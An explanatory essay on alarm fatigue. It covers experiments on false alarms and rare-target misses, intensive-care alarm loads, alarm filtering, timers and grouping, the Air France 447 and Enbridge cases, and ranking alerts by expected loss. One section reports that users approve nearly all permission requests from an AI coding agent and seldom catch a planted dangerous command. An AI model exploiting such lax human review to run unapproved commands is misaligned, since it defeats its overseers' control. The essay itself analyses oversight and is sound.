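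Being able to check alarms almost eliminated the habit of ignoring them. In the second experiment, students whose alarms were 90% false still checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time, while those whose alarms were 90% true were right only 87% of the time because they often trusted the alarm without checking. But checking also reduced output, and students in the three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 19% fewer supply orders than their counterparts in the first experiment.

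Making each check take longer changed little, but students went back to ignoring alarms when they were given a third task. People seem to tolerate very unreliable alarms as long as they have time to investigate them, and an operator with a full queue doesn't have that time.

The participants were students in sessions of well under an hour, with a few euros at stake. Even in the group that saw the fewest faulty containers, these were much more common than most industrial dangers. The experiments are better evidence about which conditions make people ignore alarms than about how many alarms a trained operator would ignore.

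### Trusting the alarm and trusting the silence

An operator also has to decide how to treat silence. The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer divided trust in an alarm into compliance, which means acting when it sounds, and reliance, which means staying calm and doing nothing when it is silent. Manzey and colleagues used this distinction in their analysis. In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance.

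The students' behaviour fits this. In the first experiment, three groups had a green light that was right at least 86% of the time. Everyone in them left the green-lit containers alone, even though 50% to 90% of their red lights were false. In the group whose green light was right only 41% of the time, some students began to rework containers the system had passed. Other researchers have found that false alarms can also reduce reliance, so the separation may not be complete.

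When people could check, a small drop in accuracy also made them rely on the light less. In the second experiment, students whose green light was right 98% of the time never checked the green-lit containers, while those whose light was right 93% of the time checked about 40% of them.

Compression changes both kinds of trust. Suppose a filter on the detector from the first table removes 95% of the false alarms but also 10% of the true ones. About 339 alarms remain, 89 of them true. The predictive value rises from 2% to 26%, so operators have good reason to comply more.

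Operators have slightly less reason to rely on silence after the filter is added, but they are unlikely to find this out. About one quiet check in 95,000 hid a dangerous condition before the filter, and about one in 9,000 does afterwards, so more than 99.9% of quiet checks are still correct. But the share of dangerous conditions that pass without an alarm has risen from 1% to 11%.

The students reacted to small changes in the green light's reliability because the researchers had told them the error rates and a buzzer had sounded at every mistake during practice. Operators who see only filtered alerts usually get neither error rates nor feedback on each mistake. They will probably trust the alarms more, and rightly so, but have no way to notice that silence is now more likely to hide a real problem.

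### Why people miss rare things even when they look

Checking an alarm helps only if the person checking recognises the problem. If 2% of alarms are true, an operator who investigates every alarm has no problem to find in 98% of them, and people are bad at spotting problems this rare.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025). Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect.

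Wolfe later gave two explanations for the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they also want stronger evidence before they say a target is present. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong support for the second explanation. People became much less willing to answer "present", while their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

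The size of the effect is less certain. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that journals favor striking results, and usable data were available for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. The effect was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Many workplaces give no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect there. But an operator who investigates an alarm and finds nothing wrong does get some feedback, which nearly always confirms that "nothing" was the right answer.

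Radiologists show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. In that session, half of the cases had cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed in normal work.

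The two readings differed in setting as well as in the number of cancers, since one was ordinary work and the other a test. The researchers argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients appeared to be real, which would have reduced misses in ordinary work. I expect being watched in the laboratory had some effect, but the result closely resembles those of experiments in which only the frequency changed.

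Operators may miss very rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

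Researchers disagree about how many of these misses are failures to see. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argues that many are hasty responses, which people correct when given the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the misses to lapses of attention. A hasty key press is a less convincing explanation for misses by radiologists, who have to report on each case, but their attention can lapse like anyone else's.

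Telling people to slow down does not seem to be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people where they had not yet looked. When the researchers added images with known targets, people found more of the real targets. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the added ones, so this method would do little for a fault nobody had thought of. In experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people who were falsely told that they had missed many cancers missed fewer afterwards but raised more false alarms.

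A filter that removes mostly false alarms raises the proportion of true ones among those that remain, which could make the person checking them more likely to recognise a real problem. This is an extrapolation from experiments on searching images, none of which used alarms.

### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have some of the heaviest alarm loads. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (Tronstad, Flaws and colleagues, 2023) reports 600,452 patient-monitor alarms over 31 days in a 27-bed Australian intensive care unit. Staff acted on 30,023 of them, or 5%. The monitors produced about 41 alarms an hour per occupied bed. With estimated ventilator alarms included, each bed had a new alarm every 69 seconds on average.

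Forty-one alarms an hour is nearly seven every ten minutes. EEMUA's guide for industrial plants lists five to ten alarms in ten minutes as likely to be over-demanding in normal operation, so a nurse with a single patient would already be in that range.

Nurses in this unit learn from experience that 19 alarms in 20 lead to no action. The 5% figure is not quite a predictive value, because a monitor may correctly report a brief drop in blood pressure that needs no treatment, and staff may fail to respond to an alarm that required action.

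Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 nurses and nurse managers at a Beijing hospital for *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. One manager said she was sometimes less attentive to alarms because harmful incidents involving them seemed rare. The nurses also blamed alarm fatigue on alarm sounds that were hard to tell apart, noisy wards and a lack of training, so the number of alarms is probably only part of the problem.

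In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) used cameras to measure how nurses responded to alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns, where each baby had a private room. Over about 2,400 hours, the monitors and ventilators of ten babies produced nearly 6,000 alarms of the most urgent kind, which also went to the nurses' handheld devices. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms, and the median time for those responses was 55 seconds.

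Half of the alarms for low blood oxygen, the most common type, lasted ten seconds or less, so many were over before anyone could have reached the room. Nurses were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, and more likely to respond when an alarm continued or the baby's condition was unstable. In the accompanying survey, nurses said they looked at the handheld device and considered what they knew about the baby before deciding whether to go. In this, they were more like the students who checked their alarms than the ones who ignored them.

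The evidence that too many alarms harm patients is weaker than the evidence that they change behaviour. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. We can't tell from the total alone how many of these patients died because staff had stopped responding to frequent alarms, and how many died for other reasons, such as an alarm that never sounded.

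Their own experiment shows that response rates are hard to interpret. Thirty nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms and dealt with 69% of them on average, while the other half faced 11 and dealt with 87%. Participants with fewer alarms also reported less workload and made fewer errors.

But the researchers had shortened the list by removing seven alarms that needed no action, and both lists contained the same eight that did. Dealing with 69% of 18 alarms means dealing with about 12, enough to cover all eight and a few others. The lower response rate could therefore come entirely from people sensibly ignoring alarms that needed no action. We can't tell from the published averages whether anyone missed more of the eight important ones.

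None of these hospital studies measured harm to patients. Together with the laboratory experiments, they are reasonable evidence that frequent false alarms and a heavy workload reduce responses to alarms. To show that this injures patients, researchers would need to change the alarm load and compare patient outcomes as well as staff behavior.

### Alarms that state how likely they are to be true

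An ordinary alarm gives the same signal for a reading just past the limit as for one far beyond it, although the second is usually more likely to mean real trouble. A likelihood alarm keeps some of this information by using more than one level, such as "warning" for a possible fault and "alarm" for a probable one.

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) compared an ordinary alarm system with a graded one in a study of 60 students. The ordinary system showed either "OK" or "Alarm", and its alarms were true half the time. The graded system added "Warning", which was true 10% of the time, and its "Alarm" was true 90% of the time. Students decided whether to acknowledge each message. If they did, they saw indicators that helped them diagnose the fault.

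The researchers scored how well students told real faults from false alarms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the first of two possible faults, students using the graded system scored 0.92 when deciding which messages to acknowledge, and those using the ordinary system scored 0.47.

That difference is less impressive than it looks, because the students with the ordinary system had almost no opportunity to score well. If every alarm looks the same and half are false, nobody can do much better than chance. The diagnosis scores are a fairer test, because both groups could use the indicators at that stage. The graded system helped less there. Students using it scored 0.97 against 0.92 for the first fault, and 0.76 against 0.66 for the second, whose indicators were sometimes misleading.

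Students tended not to respond to warnings. Suppose a system splits 100 alarms, half of them true, into 50 alarms that are 90% true and 50 warnings that are 10% true. An operator who answers every alarm and ignores every warning does half the work but misses five of the 50 real faults. Ignoring a warning has much the same effect as filtering it out, except that the operator can still see it.

Many hospital monitors also have alarm levels, but these usually describe severity. In the Dutch unit, a yellow alarm meant that blood oxygen had fallen below 85%, and a red alarm meant that it had fallen below 80%. Nurses told Joshi and colleagues that they typically did not respond to yellow alarms but wanted to keep them. Severity levels do not directly show how likely a reading is to be true.

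### Approving an AI agent's requests

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a person's computer. Many ask for permission before they run a command, so the user is like an operator who receives a long series of mostly harmless alerts. Anthropic, which develops one of these agents, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests.

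A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look at plans more closely than commands, but people also reject plans out of taste or because they have changed their minds.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

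Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a reason to present human review as weak. The testers may also have been less careful because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The decline during the session is harder to explain by the test environment, which stayed the same throughout. By the fiftieth request, a tester had seen dozens of harmless commands and no dangerous one, much like a radiologist reading a long run of normal mammograms. Tiredness or boredom could also have caused the decline, and the published figures don't show which was responsible.

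## Filtering and grouping alarms before they are shown

Together, filtering and grouping can spare an operator most of the false and repeated alarms that lead to alarm fatigue. But filtering can also remove a true alarm, and grouping can hide one among alarms attributed to a harmless cause.

### Deadbands

With a deadband, an alarm starts at one limit and clears at another, like the earlier tank alarm that started at 80% and cleared below 75%. Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, treats such an alarm as a switch with two positions. At each sample, an alarm that is off comes on with probability *a*, and an alarm that is on clears with probability *b*. In the long run, the alarm is off for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. Multiplying that by *a* gives the rate of new alarms:

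new alarms per sample = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a reading hovers around the alarm limit, with half of its samples above the limit. Without a deadband, *a* and *b* are both 0.5, and a new alarm starts every four samples on average. If an engineer adds a deadband so wide that only 5% of samples fall below the clearing limit, that average interval rises to 22 samples.

A deadband reduces new alarms much less when a healthy reading has occasional spikes. If 5% of samples cross the limit, a new alarm starts about every 21 samples without a deadband, and every 22 samples with a deadband that leaves half of the samples below the clearing limit.

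A deadband keeps the alarm on for longer, and while it is on it can't signal a second problem. If the tank level rises to 82%, falls to 76% and then climbs to 90%, the alarm sounds only once. An operator who acknowledged it and saw the level falling may not notice that the level has started rising again.

### Delay timers

Engineers handle spikes with a delay timer, which raises the alarm only after several samples in a row cross the limit. If a healthy signal crosses the limit in 5% of samples, and the samples are independent, the chance that three particular samples in a row all cross is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

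How long the timer takes to report a real fault depends on how clearly the fault shows in the signal. Let *p* be the share of samples that cross the limit and E(*n*) the average number of samples until *n* in a row have crossed. The signal first has to produce *n* − 1 crossings in a row, which takes E(*n* − 1) samples, and then comes one more sample. With probability *p* it crosses and the alarm sounds. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. So:

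E(*n*) = E(*n* − 1) + 1 + (1 − *p*) × E(*n*)

which rearranges to:

E(*n*) = (E(*n* − 1) + 1) / *p*

Some alarms are raised only after several samples in a row cross the limit. If samples are independent, a strong fault that crosses the limit in 90% of samples raises the alarm after 1.1 samples on average when one crossing is required, 2.3 when two in a row are required, and 3.7 when three are. A weak fault that crosses in 50% of samples takes 2, 6 and 14 samples.

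| Crossings required in a row | Samples between false alarms (healthy signal, 5%) | Samples to find a strong fault (90%) | Samples to find a weak fault (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 420 | 2.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 8,420 | 3.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 168,420 | 5.2 | 30 |
| 5 | 3.4 million | 6.9 | 62 |

At one sample a second, a three-sample timer reduces false alarms on a signal from one every 20 seconds to one every two hours and 20 minutes. An operator with 100 such signals would still get about seven false alarms every ten minutes.

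Many engineers assume that a timer delays all alarms equally, which Adnan points out is wrong. In the table, requiring three crossings adds 2.6 samples to the delay for the strong fault and 12 to the delay for the weak one. A timer therefore holds back mostly the faults that barely show, and a serious fault may look like that in its early stages. (Adnan counts the first faulty sample as zero, so his delays come out about one sample shorter than these.)

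Sometimes no timer can meet the limits on both errors and delay. In one of Adnan's examples, the alarm can be wrongly on in at most 4% of healthy samples and wrongly off in at most 3% of faulty ones, with an average delay of at most six samples. Only a four-sample timer meets these limits, because shorter timers make too many errors and a five-sample timer is too slow. If the average delay had to be at most three samples, no timer would meet them all.

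He also analyses a looser rule, which sounds the alarm when, say, any three of the last four samples have crossed the limit. For the signals in the table, this rule detects the weak fault after 8.8 samples instead of 14, but produces a false alarm about every 3,000 samples instead of every 8,420. Another option is to compare the average of the last few readings with the limit. In one of his simulations, averaging eight readings cut the number of samples wrongly above the limit from 39 to none and the number wrongly below it from 263 to 31, but delayed the alarm by six seconds.

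The figure of 1 in 8,000 assumes that the samples are independent, but readings taken a second apart often aren't. A bubble passing a sensor can disturb several readings in a row. If one false crossing makes the next sample 50% likely to cross as well, the chance of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. The timer would then let through 100 times as many false triggers as calculated, so engineers should test it on recorded data from the plant.

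### Shelving

Deadbands and timers work the same way all the time, whereas shelving lets an operator suppress an alarm temporarily. Suppose a worn flow sensor sets off a low-flow alarm every few minutes, and the operator shelves the alarm for eight hours while a technician finds a replacement. If the flow really fails during those hours, the low-flow alarm will not sound.

If real flow failures start at random about once every 2,000 hours, the chance of one starting within the eight hours is 0.4%. That risk may well be worth taking to silence the alarm. But if everyone forgets the alarm and it stays shelved for 30 days, the chance rises to about 30%. An expiry time, after which the alarm returns automatically, prevents this. The accelerator operators did the same job by hand when they kept personal lists of the alarms they had bypassed.

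This estimate assumes that the nuisance alarm is unrelated to the real danger. If a failing pump is shaking the pipe and making the sensor erratic, a flow failure is more likely than usual while the alarm is off.

### Alarms that depend on the plant's state

Many alarms make sense only in some conditions. Low pressure at a pump's outlet may mean trouble if the pump is running, but it is normal if an operator has switched the pump off. A state-based alarm stays silent while the pump is off. An event-based rule responds to an event, such as the pump failing, by hiding the alarms that normally follow.

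*Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), from EPRI, a US research institute for the electricity industry, reports how many alarms such rules removed. Researchers recorded the alarms from 20 simulated upsets at three US nuclear plants and applied four kinds of filter. They counted each alarm once when it started and again when it cleared, except at one plant whose simulator could not record clearing.

| Filter | Example | Average reduction |
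|---|---|---|
| Event-based | Hide alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown | 47% |
| Time delay | Ignore a flow reading that crosses its limit for under five seconds | About 15% (two plants) |
| Redundancy | Show one "level low" alarm instead of one per sensor | 13% |
| Severity | Hide "level low" once "level very low" is active | 7% |

Together, the four filters removed 85% to 91% of the alarm events after a manual reactor shutdown, one of the two events the researchers had written rules for. When a plant lost its outside power supply, the filters removed only 22% to 29%, because nobody had written rules for the electrical system. Event-based rules work well on upsets that engineers have prepared for, but operators probably need less help with those.

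The researchers also checked whether the filters would hide a second, unrelated problem. They added "maverick" alarms to several of the upsets. All of these alarms stayed on the shortened list, where operators found them more easily than on the full list.

This result is encouraging but limited, because the filters hid alarms that normally follow a shutdown, and an alarm unrelated to the shutdown is unlikely to be one of those. It would have been harder to keep an alarm that usually follows a shutdown but this time had a separate, dangerous cause. EPRI accepts that completely blocking alarms in certain states could mask one that needs attention in a situation nobody anticipated.

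Such rules also have to stop at the right time. Low pressure may be normal in the first minutes after a shutdown and a real warning an hour later, so EPRI notes that an operator may have to switch some alarms back on once the upset has passed. The rules also need accurate signals about the state of the equipment. At Milford Haven, the control system showed a shut valve as open, and a rule that relied on that signal could have hidden important alarms.

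### The stall warning on Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes a filter built into the aircraft's stall warning.

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The Airbus A330 measures this angle and sounds a warning when it passes a threshold. But the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a valid reading. If all three airspeed measurements fall below 60 knots, the software treats the angle as invalid, so the warning can't sound. BEA says the rule is meant especially to prevent spurious warnings.

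On Air France flight 447, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, the pilots' inputs destabilised the flight path, and the aircraft stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Then, at about the time the captain returned to the cockpit, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

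The software followed its rule correctly, but the pilots heard no warning both when the aircraft was flying normally and when the software could not determine whether it was. An airliner moving at less than 60 knots is normally on the ground, where there should be no warning. In the air, such a reading means that something is badly wrong with the aircraft or its sensors. The rule could also mislead pilots who responded correctly, because lowering the nose to recover from a stall could bring the measured speed back above 60 knots and restart the warning.

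The filter does not explain why the crew failed to act while the warning was sounding. AVweb notes that the pilots never referred to the warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either thought the warnings were spurious or took the aircraft's shaking as a sign that it was flying too fast. In its summary of the causes, BEA focuses on the crew's control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall.

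The BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds, according to Flying. It is impossible to know whether a continuous warning would have saved the aircraft, but it could have helped the captain most, since he returned to the cockpit as the warning stopped.

### How software groups alarms

After filtering, software can shorten the list further by grouping what is left. A full grouping process has five steps, though many products skip some of them:

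1. Take the alerts that arrive within a time window, such as five minutes.
2. Link those that come from the same equipment, or from equipment that shares a network, pipe or power supply.
3. Compare the contents of the alerts, so that two differently worded messages about one problem count as similar.
4. Look for a cause that would explain the linked alerts.
5. Show the operator a single item, called an incident, usually with the suspected cause as its title.

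Grouping alerts by time alone is unreliable, because two unrelated problems can occur in the same five minutes. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines time with shared properties. (A security operations centre is a team that reviews alerts about possible cyberattacks.) The software puts all alerts about the same computer, user or network address on a timeline and links each alert to the next. It then cuts any link that spans too long a time, and each set of alerts that remains connected becomes a group.

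Here is an invented example, with a maximum gap of 30 minutes:

| Time | Alert | Properties |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Repeated failed logins | User Ana, server A |
| 10:02 | Login from an unusual country | User Ana, server A |
| 10:03 | Contact with a suspicious address | Server A, address X |
| 10:04 | Contact with a suspicious address | Server B, address X |
| 10:05 | Security software out of date | Server C |
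| 14:00 | Password reset | User Ana |

The first four alerts form one group. The alerts at 10:00 and 10:04 have nothing in common, but the two between them link them in a chain that suggests an intruder guessed Ana's password and moved from server A to server B. The alert about server C stays on its own. So does the password reset, because it came almost four hours after the last alert about Ana, although it may well be part of the same attack.

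Chains can also link unrelated alerts. In many companies, traffic from hundreds of computers passes through one server, called a proxy. If the software treats the proxy's address as a shared property, it will link alerts from all of those computers. Eckhoff and colleagues suggest a list of values for the software to ignore when linking alerts.

Eckhoff and colleagues add this context to the alerts instead of first filtering out those that look unimportant. Failed logins are so common that a filter might well discard the one at 10:00, and the analyst would then not see how the incident began. Some alerts are ambiguous on their own, so no filter that looks at one alert at a time can sort them correctly. The method still involves some filtering, because Eckhoff and colleagues want engineers to tune out alerts that never help an analysis. It also leaves more for people to read, since the groups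 will contain false alarms along with real ones.

### AlertGuardian

A large cloud service produces so many alerts that its engineers may have to filter them before reading them. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by an internet company whose products have hundreds of millions of users. One of the company's gaming platforms produced more than 300,000 alerts a day. Across the company's systems, some alerts stayed active all the time, typically because someone had set a limit too low. Others came back at regular intervals. For example, one machine's scheduled restarts set off a burst of alerts every night.

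AlertGuardian finds such noise with an invented alert that fires every minute. A model learns which alerts tend to be active in the same minutes. A real alert that is almost always active will nearly always coincide with the invented one, so the model rates the two as similar. The filter removes every alert whose similarity to the invented one is at or above a threshold, which is normally 0.7. Lowering the threshold removes more alerts and makes it more likely that a critical one goes too. (The paper describes this the other way round, which contradicts its own rule.)

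The filter cut the platform's alerts by 95%, to about 15,000 a day. Its accuracy on critical alerts was 0.92 on a measure called F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the remaining alerts that are critical, and recall is the share of critical alerts that remain. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with an F1 score of 0.92 loses 8% of critical alerts if its precision and recall are both 92%, but about 15% if its precision is perfect and its recall is only 85%. F1 weights precision and recall equally, although an operator cares much more about recall.

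Counting alerts also doesn't show how many incidents the filter missed. An F1 of 0.92 requires a precision of at least 85%, so at least 12,700 of the 15,000 remaining alerts must have counted as critical each day. Engineers recorded only 138 incidents in nine days of data from a gaming system, or about 15 a day. If the two sets of figures are comparable, an average incident produced more than 800 critical alerts. The filter could remove many of those alerts and still show the incident. It could also remove the only alert from a rare and serious fault, and its score would hardly change.

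Yu and colleagues took their list of critical alerts from incident reports, so a fault that nobody had reported could not count as a miss. Under their method, a real fault that has gone on for weeks also looks the same as a limit that someone set too low.

Still, it did better than the alternatives tested. Two rival methods removed 87% to 91% of alerts and also lost more of the critical ones. One sorts alerts into clusters and keeps only the most typical alert in each, and the other drops any alert that closely resembles one from the past minute. Both assume that similar alerts carry the same information, which is often true, but not when the small difference between two alerts is what matters.

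Fifteen thousand alerts a day is an average of about 100 every ten minutes, which is ten times the limit that the process industries set for the period after an upset. AlertGuardian therefore has a summarising stage. Each minute, a language model reads the remaining alerts and shows the engineer nothing unless it decides they need to act. If action is needed, it writes a summary with the likely cause and a proposed solution, and lists up to five of the most relevant alerts.

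The model's decision about whether to act was right 98% of the time. If it decides as often as once a minute, a 2% error rate could mean up to 29 wrong decisions a day. The accuracy figure doesn't separate needless summaries from cases where the model wrongly stayed silent, which are far more dangerous. After the company introduced AlertGuardian, the average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21, but without a comparison group we can't tell how much of that improvement came from the system.

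AlertGuardian also suggests changes to the rules that produce alerts, and engineers decide whether to accept them. They accepted 158 of 194 proposals to merge duplicate rules, but only 30 of 285 proposals to make a rule depend on the time, for example by silencing it during a daily spike. Yu and colleagues explain that time-based conditions are error-prone when workloads vary.

### The leak alarms at Marshall

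People also group alarms. On 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge broke near Marshall, Michigan. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the spill at 843,444 gallons. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time of the report.

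The pipe broke at 5:58 p.m., in the last stages of a planned shutdown. Alarms then showed low pressure in the line. The control room staff attributed them to column separation, a gap in the oil that can form when the pressure drops and is fixed by pumping in more oil. According to Michigan Public (2012), the staff restarted the line twice, pumping for an hour the first time and at least 45 minutes the second. These restarts accounted for 81% of the spilled oil, or about 683,000 gallons.

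Someone phoned Enbridge's emergency line to report the break more than 17 hours after it happened. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, found that Enbridge had repeatedly misinterpreted the alarms and not followed approved procedures. Oil & Gas Journal's *NTSB* reports that the NTSB blamed inadequate training, among other things.

The software reported a problem without filtering or grouping these alarms, and people attributed them all to one harmless cause. A grouping program that learns from past cases can make the same mistake, because the harmless explanation was usually right. Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice* reports three column separations on the line in the previous 12 months and quotes a pipeline safety expert's estimate that 99 out of 100 leak alarms are false.

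A rough calculation shows when the staff should have changed their minds. Suppose that column separations happen three times a year and ruptures once in 30 years, and that both produce the same alarms. The odds are 90 to 1 in favour of column separation, and the chance of a rupture is about 1%. Now suppose that an hour of pumping fixes 95% of column separations and never fixes a rupture. If the alarms continue after an hour, the odds fall to 90 × 0.05, or 4.5 to 1, and the chance of a rupture rises to 18%, which is too high to justify restarting the pipeline.

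The rates for ruptures and successful restarts are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The failed restart was evidence against column separation. The repeated alarms probably reinforced the staff's belief because they were consistent with it. Software that shows a suspected cause could also show what should happen next if that cause is right, such as the pressure returning within an hour. If the predicted change doesn't happen, the software should split the group or raise a new alarm.

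### A gas leak during a power failure

An invented case shows how software could hide a dangerous alarm at every step of grouping. At 2 a.m., a power failure in one building of a chemical plant stops pumps and fans and cuts off sensor signals, setting off 40 alarms within a minute. During the same minute, a detector in the building reports a high level of flammable gas.

All 41 alarms fall within the time window. They come from the same building, and the gas detector shares an electrical circuit with several of the failed sensors, so the software links it to them. Its message also resembles theirs because all the messages contain the building's name and the word "detector". A power failure explains 40 of the 41 alarms, so the software selects it as the cause. The operator sees one incident, "Power failure, 41 alarms", and calls an electrician.

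The software scores very well on the usual measures. It reduced 41 alarms to one item, a reduction of 98%, and put 40 of the 41 in the right group, all but the gas alarm, for an accuracy of 98%. Keeping the gas alarm separate would have given the operator one more line to read and lowered the reduction to 95%.

The software could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the suspected cause explains each alarm. A power failure explains why a detector stops reporting, but it does not explain a high gas reading. A simpler safeguard is a rule that certain alarms, such as those for gas and fire, are always listed separately. Giving an incident the priority of its most urgent alarm would help less, because the operator would still see a title describing the problem as electrical.

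If gas leaks and power failures are independent, a leak will rarely start while the software is merging alarms from a power failure. Suppose the building has ten power failures a year and one gas leak every ten years, and the software merges alarms that start within two minutes of a power failure. The merging windows add up to 20 minutes a year, so a leak would start during one of them about once in 260,000 years.

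But power failures and gas leaks can have common causes. A digger may cut through a cable and a gas pipe together, or a fire may damage both. A power failure can also cause a leak, for instance if a valve fails to close without electricity. If just one power failure in 1,000 comes with a leak, the two will coincide once in 100 years, about 2,600 times as often as in the first calculation.

The assumption of independence also affects how engineers test grouping software. EPRI's maverick alarms were by definition unrelated to the main upset, so EPRI's tests covered only unrelated problems that happen to coincide, which is rare in practice. A harder test would add a second fault caused by the first, with alarms that look like part of the same upset.

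## Ranking alerts when there is time for only a few

Even after filtering and grouping, a team often has more alerts than it can read, so the order of the list determines which ones people see. If the team can review K alerts in a shift, the goal is to rank them so that reviewing the top K prevents as much harm as possible.

### Expected loss per minute

The value of reviewing an alert depends on the probability *p* that it is real, the loss *L* that a response would prevent if it is, and the handling time *t*. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *L*. *L* can be small even when the total loss is large. For example, if thieves copied a customer database last month, responding to an alert about it today will not undo much of the loss.

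When every alert takes the same time, the team should review the K alerts with the highest *p* × *L*. When times differ, a long alert can crowd out several short ones. Suppose the team has 30 minutes. One alert has an expected loss of 60 and would take the whole half hour, while three others have expected losses of 40 and take ten minutes each. Handling the three short ones prevents 120 instead of 60. The team should therefore rank alerts by the loss prevented per minute of work:

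priority = *p* × *L* / *t*

A similar rule applies when the team will get to every alert eventually but harm grows in the meantime. Let *c* be the harm that a real problem does per minute. If the team handles alert A before alert B, then B waits *t*(A) minutes longer, at an expected cost of *p*(B) × *c*(B) × *t*(A). The opposite order costs *p*(A) × *c*(A) × *t*(B). A should go first if the opposite order would cost more:

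*p*(A) × *c*(A) × *t*(B) > *p*(B) × *c*(B) × *t*(A)

Dividing both sides by *t*(A) × *t*(B) gives the same rule as before, with harm per minute in place of total loss:

*p*(A) × *c*(A) / *t*(A) > *p*(B) × *c*(B) / *t*(B)

Ranking by probability alone can give a very different order. Here are two invented alerts, with losses in thousands of dollars:

| Alert | Chance that it is real | Preventable loss | Expected loss |
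|---|---|---|---|
| Possible intruder on a payment server | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Probable adware on a laptop | 60% | 10 | 6 |

Suppose one server alert and 20 laptop alerts are waiting, each takes the same time to review, and the team has time for ten. If the software sorts by probability, the team reviews ten laptop alerts and prevents an expected loss of 10 × 6, or 60. The server alert comes last, so nobody opens it. If the software sorts by expected loss, the server alert comes first, and the team prevents an expected loss of 50 + 9 × 6, or 104. The server alert would still belong first even if it took eight times as long to review as a laptop alert.

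The rule is hard to apply when the probabilities are uncertain. If the chance of an intruder is really 0.1% rather than 1%, the server alert has an expected loss of 5 and belongs below the laptops. Few teams have seen enough intrusions on payment servers to tell these two rates apart, so the ranking is least reliable for the rare, severe cases it is supposed to keep operators from missing.

Ranking by expected loss also puts an alert that is false 99 times in 100 at the top of the list. Operators who keep finding nothing may start to skip it, as people tend to do with unreliable alarms they have no time to check. Showing the possible loss next to the alert would at least explain why it ranks first.

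### Priority classes

In most control rooms, engineers give each alarm a fixed priority in advance instead of calculating expected losses. They usually base the priority on how bad the consequences would be and how quickly the operator has to act. EEMUA and ISA suggest rating about 5% of alarms high, 15% medium and 80% low.

Fixed classes leave out the probability that an alarm is real and how long the alarm takes to handle, and they stay the same when circumstances change. But operators can understand them at a glance, and nobody has to estimate a tiny probability.

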